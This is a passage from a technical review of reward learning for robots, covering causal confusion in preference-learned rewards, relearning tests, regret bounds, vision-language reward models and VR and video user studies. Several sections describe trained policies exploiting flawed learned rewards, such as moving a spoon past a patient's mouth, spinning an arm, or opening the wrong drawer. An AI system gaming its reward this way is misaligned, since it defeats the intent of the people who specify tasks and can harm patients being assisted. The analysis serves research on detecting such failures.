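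The correlation of 0.80 shows how well the network predicts the opinions of a selected group. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues kept 22 of 49 raters, excluding those who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or strayed too far from the average opinion. This makes the data more consistent but also removes people with unusual preferences, who would still have to share a corridor with the robot. The test set contains new trajectories rated by people from the same group.

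In both rating studies, people judged moving shapes on a screen. Trepella and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out the psychological effect of sharing a room with the robot. People did share a room with the robot in the block-building study, but that study was about prediction models rather than learned rewards for the robot's own behaviour.

Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues propose using their network to train robots as well as to evaluate them. The network would then be a learned reward itself, and a planner could exploit its errors as it could with any other learned reward.

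## Assistive feeding and scratching: correct predictions and wrong behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studies how robots exploit errors in rewards learned from choices between trajectories. It uses three simulated tasks. In two of them, a robot arm assists a patient by bringing a spoonful of food to her mouth or scratching an itch on her arm. The third is Reacher, which Wulfe and colleagues also used. The learned rewards correctly predicted more than 90% of new choices, but most policies trained on them did badly.

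### From choices to a reward

The learner receives pairs of trajectories, with the better one in each pair labelled. It models the choice with the formula from the two-route example, except that a trajectory's reward is the sum of a neural network's outputs over all its steps. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the recorded choices. *Held-out preference accuracy* is the share of new pairs in which the preferred trajectory has the higher learned reward, like the win rate that Hwang and colleagues used for the coffee mug.

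The preference labels in these experiments came from each task's true reward rather than from people, and always favoured the trajectory that earned more reward. To get good and bad trajectories, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward and then replaced between 0 and 100 per cent of its actions with random ones, in steps of 20 per cent. Their largest training set contains all 52,326 pairs from 324 trajectories, and the test set contains all 1,770 pairs from 60 others.

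They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Held-out accuracy | Policy trained on | Success | Score under true reward | Score under learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 10% | −42.7 | 45.0 |
| Reacher | 96.6% | True reward | 83% | −5.6 | 3.4 |
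| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 60% | −27.4 | 277.2 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | True reward | 99% | 128.9 | 124.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 1% | −47.2 | 16.6 |
| Scratching | 92.8% | True reward | 97% | 248.4 | 10.3 |

The last column shows that in all three tasks, the failed policy scores higher than the successful one under the learned reward, so the reward itself is wrong. If training had only failed to optimise a good reward, the successful policy would score higher. This happened in HalfCheetah, a running task, where the successful policy scored 816 under the learned reward and the failed one scored 191.

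The high accuracy is less impressive than it looks because most test pairs are easy. If the 60 test trajectories were divided equally among the six levels of randomness, about 1,500 of the 1,770 pairs would compare different levels. A reward that only detected jerky, random movement would probably rank most of those pairs correctly.

More data raised accuracy in all three tasks but didn't reliably improve the policies. Success in the feeding task rose from 6 per cent with the smallest training set (780 pairs) to 60 per cent with the largest. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the policy's true score fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

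### Behind the patient's head

In the feeding task, nearly all the trajectories approach the patient from the front. Let x be the spoon's position in metres on a line through her head, negative in front of the mouth, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. A sensible reward for closeness is −|x|. But while the spoon is in front of her mouth, −|x| equals x, so at 10 centimetres away both are −0.1. The two rewards therefore predict the same choices between trajectories that stay in front, however many pairs the learner sees. A robot that maximises −|x| stops at the mouth, but one that maximises x continues past it.

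Tien and colleagues found this error in their learned reward, which correctly ranked feeding the patient above spilling the food but ranked moving the spoon towards the back of her head higher still. They traced the error by calculating how the reward changes with each input at each moment of a trajectory. Moving the spoon further in the same direction should increase the reward until the spoon reaches the mouth and decrease it after that, but it kept increasing the learned reward even after the spoon had passed the mouth.

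Even if the test set had included a few trajectories behind the head, the accuracy score might not have revealed the problem. If 2 per cent of the test pairs depend on what happens there, a reward that gets all of them wrong can still score 98 per cent.

Tien and colleagues call this error *causal confusion*. The learner relies on something that accompanies success in the training data but doesn't make a trajectory good. In Reacher, it relied on joint speed, which happened to be slightly higher in good states. Suppose the learned reward adds 0.01 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the training data go up to 5, this adds at most 0.05 and hardly affects any comparison. But an arm spinning at a speed of 200 would gain 2 points at every step, which could outweigh everything it loses by missing the target. The trained policy did fold its arm and spin very fast. The learned reward correctly ranked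 an arm that was only folded below a successful reach, but the training data contained no spinning like this.

Such errors have little effect on a test that uses randomly chosen trajectories, but training steers the policy towards them. In the scratching task, the policy learned to turn the last section of the arm in circles while staying near the itch.

### Distractors, capacity, noise and missing information

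Tien and colleagues varied four factors that might worsen causal confusion. The first was the number of *distractors*, inputs such as joint angles and speeds that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, performance fell almost linearly as they added distractors, and removing them all improved it greatly. Removing them didn't help in the feeding task, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the robot needs.

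Larger reward networks gave mixed results. With the most data, performance in the feeding task improved steadily with network size, but in Reacher, performance rose and then fell below that of the smallest network. In one comparison, the larger network's learned reward was closer to the true reward in EPIC distance on the training trajectories (0.21 against 0.23) but further from it on the states that the trained policy visited (0.71 against 0.60).

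Errors in the labels led to much worse policies with little loss of accuracy in the learned rewards. One simulated person chose between trajectories with the probabilities from the two-route formula instead of always picking the better one, and so mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of the pairs. The resulting reward was at least as accurate on the test pairs as the one learned from perfect labels, but the policy trained on it performed far worse. Across these experiments, some rewards with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to worse policies than others with 98.5 per cent.

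When the reward network could not observe the food, it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth whether or not anything was left on it. Success in the feeding task was 4 per cent, compared with 97 per cent when the network had all the relevant information. A policy with the same limited view but trained on the true reward succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward and not for doing the task. (The 97 per cent is well above the 60 per cent in the main experiment, where the network also had all the relevant information. The size of the failure evidently depends on details of the training.)

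The scratching task remained unsolved even with more data, a larger network, perfect labels, all the relevant information and no distractors. A proper scratch requires touching the right place, moving far enough from the previous point of contact and not pressing too hard. The network did not learn to combine these conditions from its inputs. When Tien and colleagues added a single input that indicated whether a scratch had just occurred, performance rose sharply. This supports FERL's approach of teaching important features separately.

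Tien and colleagues tried two repairs, and both failed. The first used a second network to recognise states unlike the training data and penalised the policy for entering them. The policy learned to exploit that network's errors as well and did even worse. The second repair collected new labels during training. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten trajectories from the latest policy with each other and with the earlier ones, then updated the reward. The test error stayed very low, but the policy remained poor, even though the new labels should have corrected the reward in the states it had reached.

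### Training a new policy on a finished reward

Many methods train the reward and a policy together. The policy produces trajectories, a person or program compares them, the reward changes, and the policy trains on the new reward. Researchers often report how well this policy does at the end. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023) instead use a *relearning test*, in which they freeze the finished reward and train a new policy on it from scratch. The adversarial IRL rewards in Gleave and colleagues' maze failed this test.

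McKinney and colleagues ran the test on HalfCheetah with simulated preferences. They varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from one million to eight million steps in total, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse.

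McKinney and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from the comparisons used to train the reward. A policy that trains for longer soon runs well, so most of the comparisons are between two good runs. Little of the reward's training data then covers the stages between falling over and running, which a new policy has to pass through. The original policy went through those stages while the reward was still changing, so it never needed the finished reward to guide it through them. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, and extra training had no clear effect in their smaller grid environments.

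One of those environments has two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original policy soon stays there, so the training data contains little about the outer room, and a network can by chance assign a very high reward to a cell in it. With a single network as the reward, many new policies beat the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original.

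Averaging works here because the networks make different mistakes. If their errors in an unvisited cell are independent, averaging five networks reduces the typical error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which makes a false peak less likely to exceed the reward in the inner room. Averaging would help much less with the spoon behind the patient's head, because five networks trained on frontal approaches could all learn the same wrong rule.

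McKinney and colleagues argue that if only the original policy works, the method should not be described as learning a reward function. The test requires another round of training and a way to score the result, for which their experiments used the ground truth.

### When a low error limits regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, proves that low training error does not ensure low regret. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, a short calculation shows why and what is needed to guarantee low regret.

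Let D(s, a) be the proportion of the data in which the robot takes action a in state s, and let ε be the average absolute error of the learned reward over the data. Each combination of state and action contributes D(s, a) times its own error to the average. Its error is therefore at most ε/D(s, a). If D_min is the proportion for the rarest combination, the learned reward is within ε/D_min of the true reward everywhere. The bound that Brown and colleagues proved for rewards with a known maximum error then gives

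regret ≤ 2ε / (D_min(1 − γ))

for a robot that follows the best policy for the learned reward.

Suppose holding the spoon behind the patient's head accounts for one in 10,000 data points, and the learned reward is correct except there, where it is 10 instead of 0. The average error is only 0.001. The true reward for holding the spoon at the mouth is 1 per step, with γ = 0.9, so a robot that stays at the mouth earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under the learned reward, staying behind the head would earn 100, so the robot goes there and earns a true reward of 0. The formula guarantees only that the regret is below 200. To guarantee a regret below 1, the average error would have to be below 0.000005.

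The guarantee therefore requires data on every action in every state, and an error that is small relative to how often the rarest state-action pair appears. No nonzero error is safe for every dataset, because the bad state could be rarer still. If that state is missing from the data, even zero error gives no guarantee. Held-out preference accuracy gives weaker assurance than ε because it doesn't measure the size of the errors.

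A guarantee is also possible again if the robot stays close to behaviour that the data covers well. Penalties like the one Tien and colleagues tried are meant to keep it there. They can fail if the measure of closeness is inaccurate, or if the initial behaviour already includes mistakes that the learned reward scores too highly.

### Reward models that watch videos

Since 2025, much of the work on robot rewards has moved to *vision-language models*, networks that take images and text as input. Given an instruction and a video of a robot, such a model estimates how much of the task the robot completed. One model can provide rewards for many tasks, including new ones. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two models to score whole episodes from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion).

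Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues produced failures by changing the instructions. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot gets a low score when paired with the instruction "clean the pot". They also cut successful videos short. Their benchmark contains 2,831 episodes with human-checked labels, and the main measure is the average distance between predicted and correct scores. The larger RoboReward model had an average error of 0.67, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5 mini and 0.91 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robot data.

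Lee and colleagues also tested whether these errors predict what a robot learns. In three simulated tasks, they trained policies with reward models taken from different stages of training. The reward models' accuracy on held-out episodes had a correlation of 0.83 with the policies' success, so a linear fit explains about 69 per cent of the variation in success. But the comparison is mainly between better and worse versions of one model on the tasks it was trained for, so it is less informative about two different models with similar scores.

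On a real arm, they trained policies for two new tasks and ran 20 trials of each.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person who marks each success | 75% | 90% |

The order of the two models matches the benchmark, but with only two models this would happen by chance half the time. The remaining gap to human rewards is a more useful finding.

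Several papers from 2026 report similar agreement. *Robometer* (2026), about another general reward model, finds that improvements in its offline measures carried over to policies in two simulated tasks. In *Grana* (2026), which compares four reward sources, those with lower offline error led to equal or higher success on two real tasks. The best source succeeded in 13 of 20 trials on one task and 8 of 12 on the other, compared with 10 and 5 for the strongest alternatives, so a few trials could have changed the order.

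Other results show how much an average score can leave out. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, showed a language model a video of a robot folding a shirt and gave it the instruction "unfold the shirt". The model wrote a formula that rewarded any change between frames. In their own method, a model describes the video without being told the task, then assesses the description against the instruction. Similar benchmark scores evidently didn't lead to similar policies. With Gemini 3 Flash, the method roughly matched RoboReward and Robometer on the benchmarks, but in training on real robots they report gains in success of 95, 15 and 45 per cent over the alternatives they tested, which included Robometer.

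*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can change the reward for the same trajectory. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy trained only on a vision-language model's rewards earned increasing reward but never completed the task.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A rising success rate can also hide a problem. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle one of several drawers. They scored the policies using the simulator's record of the drawers' positions, then ran some of them on a real arm. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the arm succeeded and the percentage in which it failed by opening the upper drawer instead.

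| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| Robometer | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Actual task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Anyone who measured only success would conclude that both learned rewards worked. Robometer had also passed an accuracy test. When Luo and colleagues compared random successes and failures of the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85 per cent of the time. For successes and wrong drawers, the figure was only 54 per cent. Wrong drawers made up about 17 per cent of the failures, so the overall figure implies about 91 per cent for the remaining ones:

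0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 = 0.85

Most failures accomplish nothing and are easy to recognise, and they dominate the average.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the initial probability of each trajectory by exp(R̂/β), where R̂ is the learned reward and a larger β means a stronger penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to one. In an invented example, the initial policy succeeds 15 per cent of the time, with a learned reward of 0.6, opens the wrong drawer 15 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0.5, and fails in other ways 70 per cent of the time, with a reward of 0.1. With β = 0.5, success rises to 28 per cent and wrong drawers rise to 23 per cent. Wrong drawers become more common even though the reward ranks all three outcomes correctly, because they score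 well above the other failures.

Researchers can check for this before training, because it depends only on how the reward scores the initial policy's behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested this check on a cube-stacking task with three arrangements. They predicted that training with Robometer would increase stacking of the wrong cube in only one arrangement. It rose from 20 to 69 per cent in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two. But the check requires someone to think of wrong-object failures and count them separately.

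They also found a way to fix this type of error. Before scoring a video, they re-rendered it with every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, so opening the upper drawer earned no reward. On the real arm, the success rate was then 18.3 per cent and the wrong-drawer rate was 10.8 per cent, close to the results of training on actual task completion.

### One dataset, four rewards

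When a robot learns by trial and error, its performance depends on luck in exploration as well as the quality of the reward. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, avoid this by keeping the data fixed. They collected 150 demonstrations on a real arm for three tasks: putting an object in a basket, a bottle on a plate and a knife on a glove. Four reward models then labelled every step of the same recordings. For each set of labels, they trained a policy by *offline reinforcement learning*, which uses only existing recordings. They used Implicit Q-Learning, an algorithm that estimates how much reward the recorded actions lead to and imitates the better ones more strongly. They kept the policy network and all the settings the same, and tested each policy ten times per task.

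The paper's own model, DiTaR, predicts how a task should continue from the preceding frames and the instruction. It gives a positive reward when the video moves closer to this prediction. Policies trained with DiTaR succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for ReWiND, 8 for Diffusion Reward and 5 for VIPER. ReWiND estimates progress, while Diffusion Reward and VIPER reward videos to which a prediction model assigns a high probability. If the trials are independent, the 95 per cent intervals for the success rates are about 66 to 93 per cent for DiTaR and 27 to 61 per cent for ReWiND, so DiTaR's lead is unlikely to be due to luck in the trials. The order of the bottom two is uncertain. These intervals don't include any variation from retraining the policies.

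The policies differ only in their reward labels, but the experiment lacks a policy that simply imitates the demonstrations without any reward. A similar baseline was important in Li and colleagues' simulations, where the robots also received a signal for completing the task. On one set of tasks, robots succeeded 75 per cent of the time with the completion signal alone and 88 per cent with DiTaR added, but adding one of the other models instead reduced success to between 31 and 55 per cent. On the real arm, DiTaR may likewise have improved on imitation, or it may only have done less harm than the other models.

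Using only demonstrations also makes the test easier. The recordings presumably contain few serious failures, and offline training keeps the policy near the recorded actions, so the policy has little opportunity to discover a behaviour like the spoon behind the head. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes relabelling as a test of whether a reward stays meaningful on data that includes partial and failed attempts. It also warns that a better policy doesn't by itself prove that the reward measures progress accurately.

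The protocol in *Dream2Reward* (2026) addresses both gaps. For each of four tasks, it trains a baseline imitation policy on 50 demonstrations. That policy then produces 50 more trajectories, including failures, and each reward model labels all 100.

Li and colleagues' data also shows that some offline tests predict a policy's success poorly. The researchers shuffled frames in videos of good demonstrations, which should lower the reward, and changed the camera angle, which should not change it. The table gives the change in reward on real videos for one test of each kind, alongside the success of the resulting policies.

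| Reward model | Shuffled segments (should fall) | Camera turned by 8° (size of change, should be small) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiTaR | −7.0% | 4.3% | 83% |
| ReWiND | +19.1% | 30.0% | 43% |
| Diffusion Reward | −1.6% | 34.7% | 27% |
| VIPER | −11.8% | 16.1% | 17% |

VIPER responded most strongly to the shuffling and came second in the camera test, yet it produced the worst policy. ReWiND produced the second-best policy even though it gave shuffled videos a higher reward than the originals.

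## Two studies in which people experienced the behaviour

Li and colleagues could judge their robot by counting how often a bottle ended up on a plate. Counting successes works less well when a robot feeds or washes someone, because the outcome depends on how that person moves, and they may dislike a result that counts as a success. In two studies, people rated a robot's behaviour after experiencing or watching it.

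In *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020), participants received care in virtual reality from robots trained on simulated people. Erickson and colleagues wrote the reward functions by hand, so their study tests the simulated people and not reward inference. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019), participants taught a reward to a physical robot and then watched how it behaved.

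### Care robots trained on simulated patients

Erickson and colleagues trained two robots, the PR2 and the Jaco, for four tasks: feeding, giving a drink, scratching an itch and washing an arm. In the feeding task, the robot earned reward for moving the spoon towards the patient's mouth and for getting food into it, and lost reward for dropping food or pressing too hard. A trial succeeded if at least 75 per cent of the food reached her mouth. In the washing task, the robot had to wipe off at least 30 per cent of the markers on her arm.

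Each policy trained on 50,000 trials of 20 seconds. The simulated patients were a man and a woman of average build. The position of their arms or head changed from trial to trial, but they stayed still during each trial, their heights never changed, and they never bent at the waist.

When members of the laboratory took the patient's place in virtual reality, the robots often failed to bring the scratching tool or washcloth closer to the body. Erickson and colleagues traced this mainly to differences in height and to bending at the waist. Leaning over by 10 degrees moves the head of someone with a 55-centimetre torso by almost 10 centimetres. The robots receive the position of the head or the arm joints as input, so a tall or leaning person can produce inputs that never occurred in training, and the robots then behave more or less arbitrarily.

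The researchers then retrained the policies, varying the torso from 44 to 64 centimetres for women and from 50 to 70 for men, and setting each waist joint at a random angle of up to 10 degrees either way. Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 tried both sets of policies. They wore a headset, sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed, and controlled the virtual patient's head, arms and upper body with their own movements. The table shows the success rates as percentages.

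| Task and robot | Original policy, simulated people | Original policy, participants | Revised policy, participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding, PR2 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Feeding, Jaco | 75 | 63 | 45 |
| Drinking, PR2 | 59 | 75 | 75 |
| Drinking, Jaco | 32 | 0 | 42 |
| Scratching, PR2 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Scratching, Jaco | 48 | 0 | 62 |
| Washing, PR2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Washing, Jaco | 28 | 0 | 0 |
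| Average, PR2 | 46 | 50 | 55 |
| Average, Jaco | 46 | 16 | 37 |

The revised policies scored about as well as the originals in simulation, so nobody could have predicted from those scores that they would work better with people. More simulated trials with the original patients would not have helped, because each of those patients had one of the same two torsos.

The original PR2 policies averaged 46 per cent in simulation and 50 per cent with participants, but these averages are close only because better results with participants at feeding and drinking nearly cancelled out worse results at scratching and washing. The policies probably did better at feeding and drinking because participants could lean towards the spoon or the cup, whereas the simulated patients, much like the scripted pedestrian in the doorway, never helped the robot. Some people who need a robot to feed them cannot lean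 towards it, so testing with able-bodied participants may have made the PR2 look more capable than it would be in practice.

The Jaco's success rate at feeding fell from 63 to 45 per cent after the retraining, although its average reward barely changed (37 before and 36 after). Each participant tried each policy once per task, so 63 per cent is five people out of eight. The 45 per cent can't be a simple count of successes, since no number out of eight gives it, but the drop is equivalent to one or two people. It could be chance, or the more varied bodies may have made feeding harder to learn. The Jaco's gains in drinking and scratching are more convincing, because the original policies never succeeded with anyone on those tasks.

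Erickson and colleagues also checked whether the new simulated bodies resembled the participants'. Torso height (p = .29) and head position (p = .26) no longer differed significantly, but with so few people, this doesn't show that the bodies match. More importantly, the participants' torsos, at 51 to 58 centimetres, all lay within the new training range. Someone with a much shorter torso, such as a child, would again be outside it.

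### What the participants felt, and what they couldn't feel

Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7: that the robot had assisted them successfully, that they felt comfortable, that they would feel safe with a real robot, and that the speed was appropriate. With the original policies, they rated success significantly below the neutral value of 4, with averages of 3.3 for scratching and 1.2 for washing. With the revised policies, they rated success significantly above neutral, and their ratings of success, comfort and safety were all higher than with the original policies (p < .001 for each).

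These p-values are too small for a comparison of eight people. The researchers used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which can't give a two-sided p-value below .0078 with eight pairs, even if everybody prefers the same option. They must have counted each trial separately, and each participant did eight trials with each set of policies. If all eight participants rated the revised policies higher on average, the result would still be significant, at .0078. But the practice trials before each task always used a revised policy, so participants had already learned to work with the kind of robot they later rated higher.

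The ratings also provide a check on the experimenters' definition of success. Participants generally rated the revised policies as successful, although by the written criterion the PR2 succeeded in 55 per cent of trials and the Jaco in 37. Neither robot ever met the criterion for washing, but the average reward for washing rose from −87 to −18 for the PR2 and from −126 to −16 for the Jaco. Patients may give credit for partial help that falls short of a success threshold.

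Comfort and safety are harder to judge in virtual reality. Participants could see the washcloth touch the virtual arm but couldn't feel it. The reward function penalised the robots for using too much force, but participants couldn't tell whether this worked. This limitation is common. According to *Feel the Presence* (2026), even studies of physical contact with virtual robots usually rely on hand controllers or hand tracking and give no sensation of touch or force.

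*Exploring Immersive Social-Physical Interaction with Virtual Characters through Coordinated Robotic Encountered-Type Contact* (2025) found that physical contact significantly changed how much participants enjoyed an encounter with a virtual character and how connected they felt to it. Contact had no significant overall effect on comfort, but comfort was a third of a point lower on a seven-point scale without contact than with static contact. The confidence interval (0.09 to 0.58) extended past the half-point limit the researchers had set for treating the two as equivalent. A care robot that pressed too hard could make a much larger difference to comfort.

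Each trial lasted 20 seconds, which was long enough to reveal that a robot was moving in the wrong direction but too short to show whether someone would want it to feed them three times a day.

### Demonstrations followed by choices

Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, combines demonstrations with people's choices between two trajectories. A demonstration contains a lot of information, but people find it difficult to steer a robot arm well. Choosing is easier but provides little information. DemPref therefore uses demonstrations to find the approximate weights of a linear reward, then asks for choices to refine them.

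The demonstrations give every possible weight vector w, with a length of at most 1, a probability proportional to

exp(β Σ w·Φ(ξ))

where the sum covers the demonstrations ξ. MaxEnt IRL would also divide by the sum Z over all possible trajectories for each demonstration, and Z depends on the weights too. Without this division, the formula favours weights that give the demonstrations a high reward, even if other trajectories would score higher still. For example, if the feature counts of the demonstrations add up to (3, 4), the most probable weights are always (0.6, 0.8), whatever else the robot could have done. The choices that follow can correct such an error.

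To select a question, the program looks for two trajectories such that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. This is called *volume removal*.

In simulation, Palan and colleagues measured weight alignment in three tasks: driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching for a goal with the arm of a Fetch robot. With one demonstration, DemPref needed 10 questions to reach an alignment that took 30 questions without a demonstration in the driving task, 35 in the landing task and 20 in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues also state that each run had 25 questions, so the figures of 30 and 35 must be extrapolations or come from longer runs. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning in the reaching task. Palan and colleagues attribute this to poor demonstrations, but a planner with access to the true reward produced them, and real people would probably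 give worse ones.

### A tie in simulation, a clear preference among people

Fifteen people, six of them with experience in robotics, then taught a physical Fetch robot to reach a goal while avoiding a box and staying close to the table. Each used two systems, Bayesian IRL and DemPref, in varying order. Bayesian IRL estimates a probability distribution over the weights from demonstrations alone. Participants gave it five demonstrations, steering the arm with a keyboard. For DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions.

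The researchers trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward and ran three of the resulting trajectories on the real arm, with the objects arranged differently than during teaching. These participants watched the robot act on the complete reward they had taught it, whereas the novices who taught features to the coffee arm saw only pictures.

Participants preferred DemPref when asked which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use for a similar task (p = .02 for each). They also rated the DemPref robot significantly higher for accomplishing the task, on a scale from 1 to 7. Palan and colleagues show the average ratings in a chart without listing them, so the size of the difference can only be estimated.

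Based on the simulated experiments, the two systems should have tied, because Palan and colleagues had chosen the amounts of data so that a simulated person's weights would converge about equally well with both. But real people's demonstrations were worse than the planner's. One participant wrote "I had a hard time controlling the robot", and several others had similar complaints. Bayesian IRL relied entirely on these demonstrations, whereas DemPref could use the answers to correct them.

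The new arrangement also showed that many of the IRL rewards put too much weight on avoiding the box. In one test scene, the box stood closer to the robot than it had during teaching, and the arm often didn't try to reach the goal. The learned penalty for going near the box outweighed the reward for reaching the goal. Omitting Z may have contributed if the baseline used the same formula, because a reward learned without Z favours whatever the demonstrations contain a lot of, including distance from the box.

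The simulated person may therefore not have caused the wrong prediction. The tie was in weight alignment, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora showed that equally aligned weights can lead to very different behaviour. Palan and colleagues could have checked this by training policies on the rewards learned from the simulated person and testing them in the same new scenes. If those policies had done equally well, the participants' clumsy demonstrations would explain the difference. If the IRL policies had failed there too, the wrong prediction would have come from using weight alignment as the measure.

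The participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297), although it required only one demonstration. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so they spent more than 11 minutes waiting for 15 questions. One participant also found the questions tricky to understand. The simulations measure teaching effort by the number of questions, which doesn't account for the waiting or the confusion.

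The ratings have their own limits. The instructions told participants what the robot should achieve, so "the robot did what I wanted" partly means it did what the experimenters wanted. Participants presumably also knew which system had produced each set of movements, since they had just used both. They watched the arm avoid a box but did not share its space, so the study provides little evidence about whether anybody would feel safe next to it. Palan and colleagues also tested only the basic version of DemPref with people. In simulation, they had improved it by asking for rankings of several trajectories and by including the person's own demonstration among the options.

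### Questions that only a program would answer patiently

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), the later journal version, found a flaw in volume removal, the method DemPref uses to choose its questions. Each of the two possible answers is expected to remove a share of the weights, and the shares add up to 1. Volume removal picks the question whose smaller share is largest, so the best possible score is 0.5. A question about two identical trajectories gets that score, because a person would pick each one half of the time, even though the answer reveals nothing.

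The journal version replaces volume removal with information gain, which gives such a question a score of zero. In simulation, the weights became aligned faster and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. Fifteen real people then answered questions about two simulated tasks, driving and tossing an object into a basket, and twelve answered questions about the physical Fetch. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < .005). In the simulated tasks, they also compared the trajectories that each method's reward produced, and significantly preferred those from information gain.

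The simulation predicted correctly here because the simulated people made mistakes. They chose between trajectories with the probabilities from the two-route formula, so they gave more wrong answers when the options were similar. Those errors were a rough measure of how difficult the choice would be for real people. But the simulated demonstrations for DemPref included nothing like a person struggling with a keyboard.

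Both studies are small even for the field. *A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) covers 84 studies, with a median of 36 participants.

### The same robot in a headset and on the factory floor

Erickson and colleagues describe virtual reality as a stepping stone to real assistance, and they did not repeat their study with physical robots. Howey, Schreiter and colleagues (2026) compared virtual and physical encounters with another kind of machine in *Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs*. Ten employees of a forklift manufacturer stood still while a driverless warehouse vehicle steered around them along three paths, once on the factory floor and once in virtual reality. They squeezed a trigger whenever they felt threatened and rated each encounter from 1 ("much too unsafe") to 5 ("much safer than necessary").

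The path that passed closest felt least safe in both settings. But ratings were 0.7 points lower in virtual reality on average, and participants said the vehicle seemed closer and faster there. Three said they felt less safe in the headset even though they knew nothing could hit them. For the widest path, the median rating was 3 in virtual reality and 4 in the factory. If 3 means the distance is about right, a designer who tested only in virtual reality would choose the widest path, even though the factory ratings suggest that workers would accept a closer one.

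Howey and colleagues treat these findings as indicative because the study had only ten participants. The participants also stood still, and the setting may have a different effect when people have to move.

In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested a task with a lot of movement. Participants guarded computer servers in two university buildings with the help of two patrolling robots. Fourteen people walked around the real buildings, and another fourteen used an on-screen replica, where they moved at their own measured walking speed.

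The groups did not differ significantly in performance, trust in the robots or awareness of what was going on. However, with 14 people per group, a study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.1 standard deviations, which is a very large effect. The study could have missed smaller differences.

The two groups also did the task differently. In the real buildings, most participants stayed in the monitoring room and went out only when necessary, and some compared the robots to security cameras or pagers. Participants at the screen patrolled more and tended to describe the robots as assistants. They found the task more mentally demanding and less physically demanding than the people who had to walk. The two groups' scores were similar, but a robot that learned from the screen group where its human partners usually go would have learned the wrong habits for the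 real buildings.

### Watching a video of a robot

Video is cheaper still, because participants can take part from home. *Framing Effects on Privacy Concerns about a Home Telepresence Robot* (2019) reports that earlier work by Woods and colleagues found strong general agreement between people's reactions to a real robot approaching them and to a video of one. The paper also warns about using video for situations that require interaction. For example, babies enjoy a live video link with their mothers but become distressed by a recording, in which the mother no longer responds to them.

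Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Vid2Real HRI*, compared how people responded on video and in person to a four-legged robot that needs someone to open a door. Online, 385 people watched first-person videos of four versions of the encounter. In person, 13 people met a robot that only waited at the door, and another 13 met one that looked at them and asked for help. The table shows average ratings of the robot's social intelligence on a five-point scale and two measures of willingness to help. Online participants rated from 1 to 5 whether the person in the video acted as they would have.

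| Robot | Social intelligence, video | Social intelligence, real | Would act like the person in the video | Opened the real door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 3.15 | 3.43 | 3.37 | 1 of 13 |
| Looks and asks | 3.83 | 3.95 | 4.38 | 11 of 13 |

The robot that asked for help did better on every measure, and the difference in social intelligence was similar in both settings (0.68 on video and 0.52 at the door). But the video participants overestimated how much they would help the robot that waited. Their average rating, which Hauser and colleagues use as a measure of compliance, was 3.37, above the middle of the scale, yet only one person in 13 opened the door for that robot. It is easier to recognise that a robot needs help when watching a video of it than when walking into a building.

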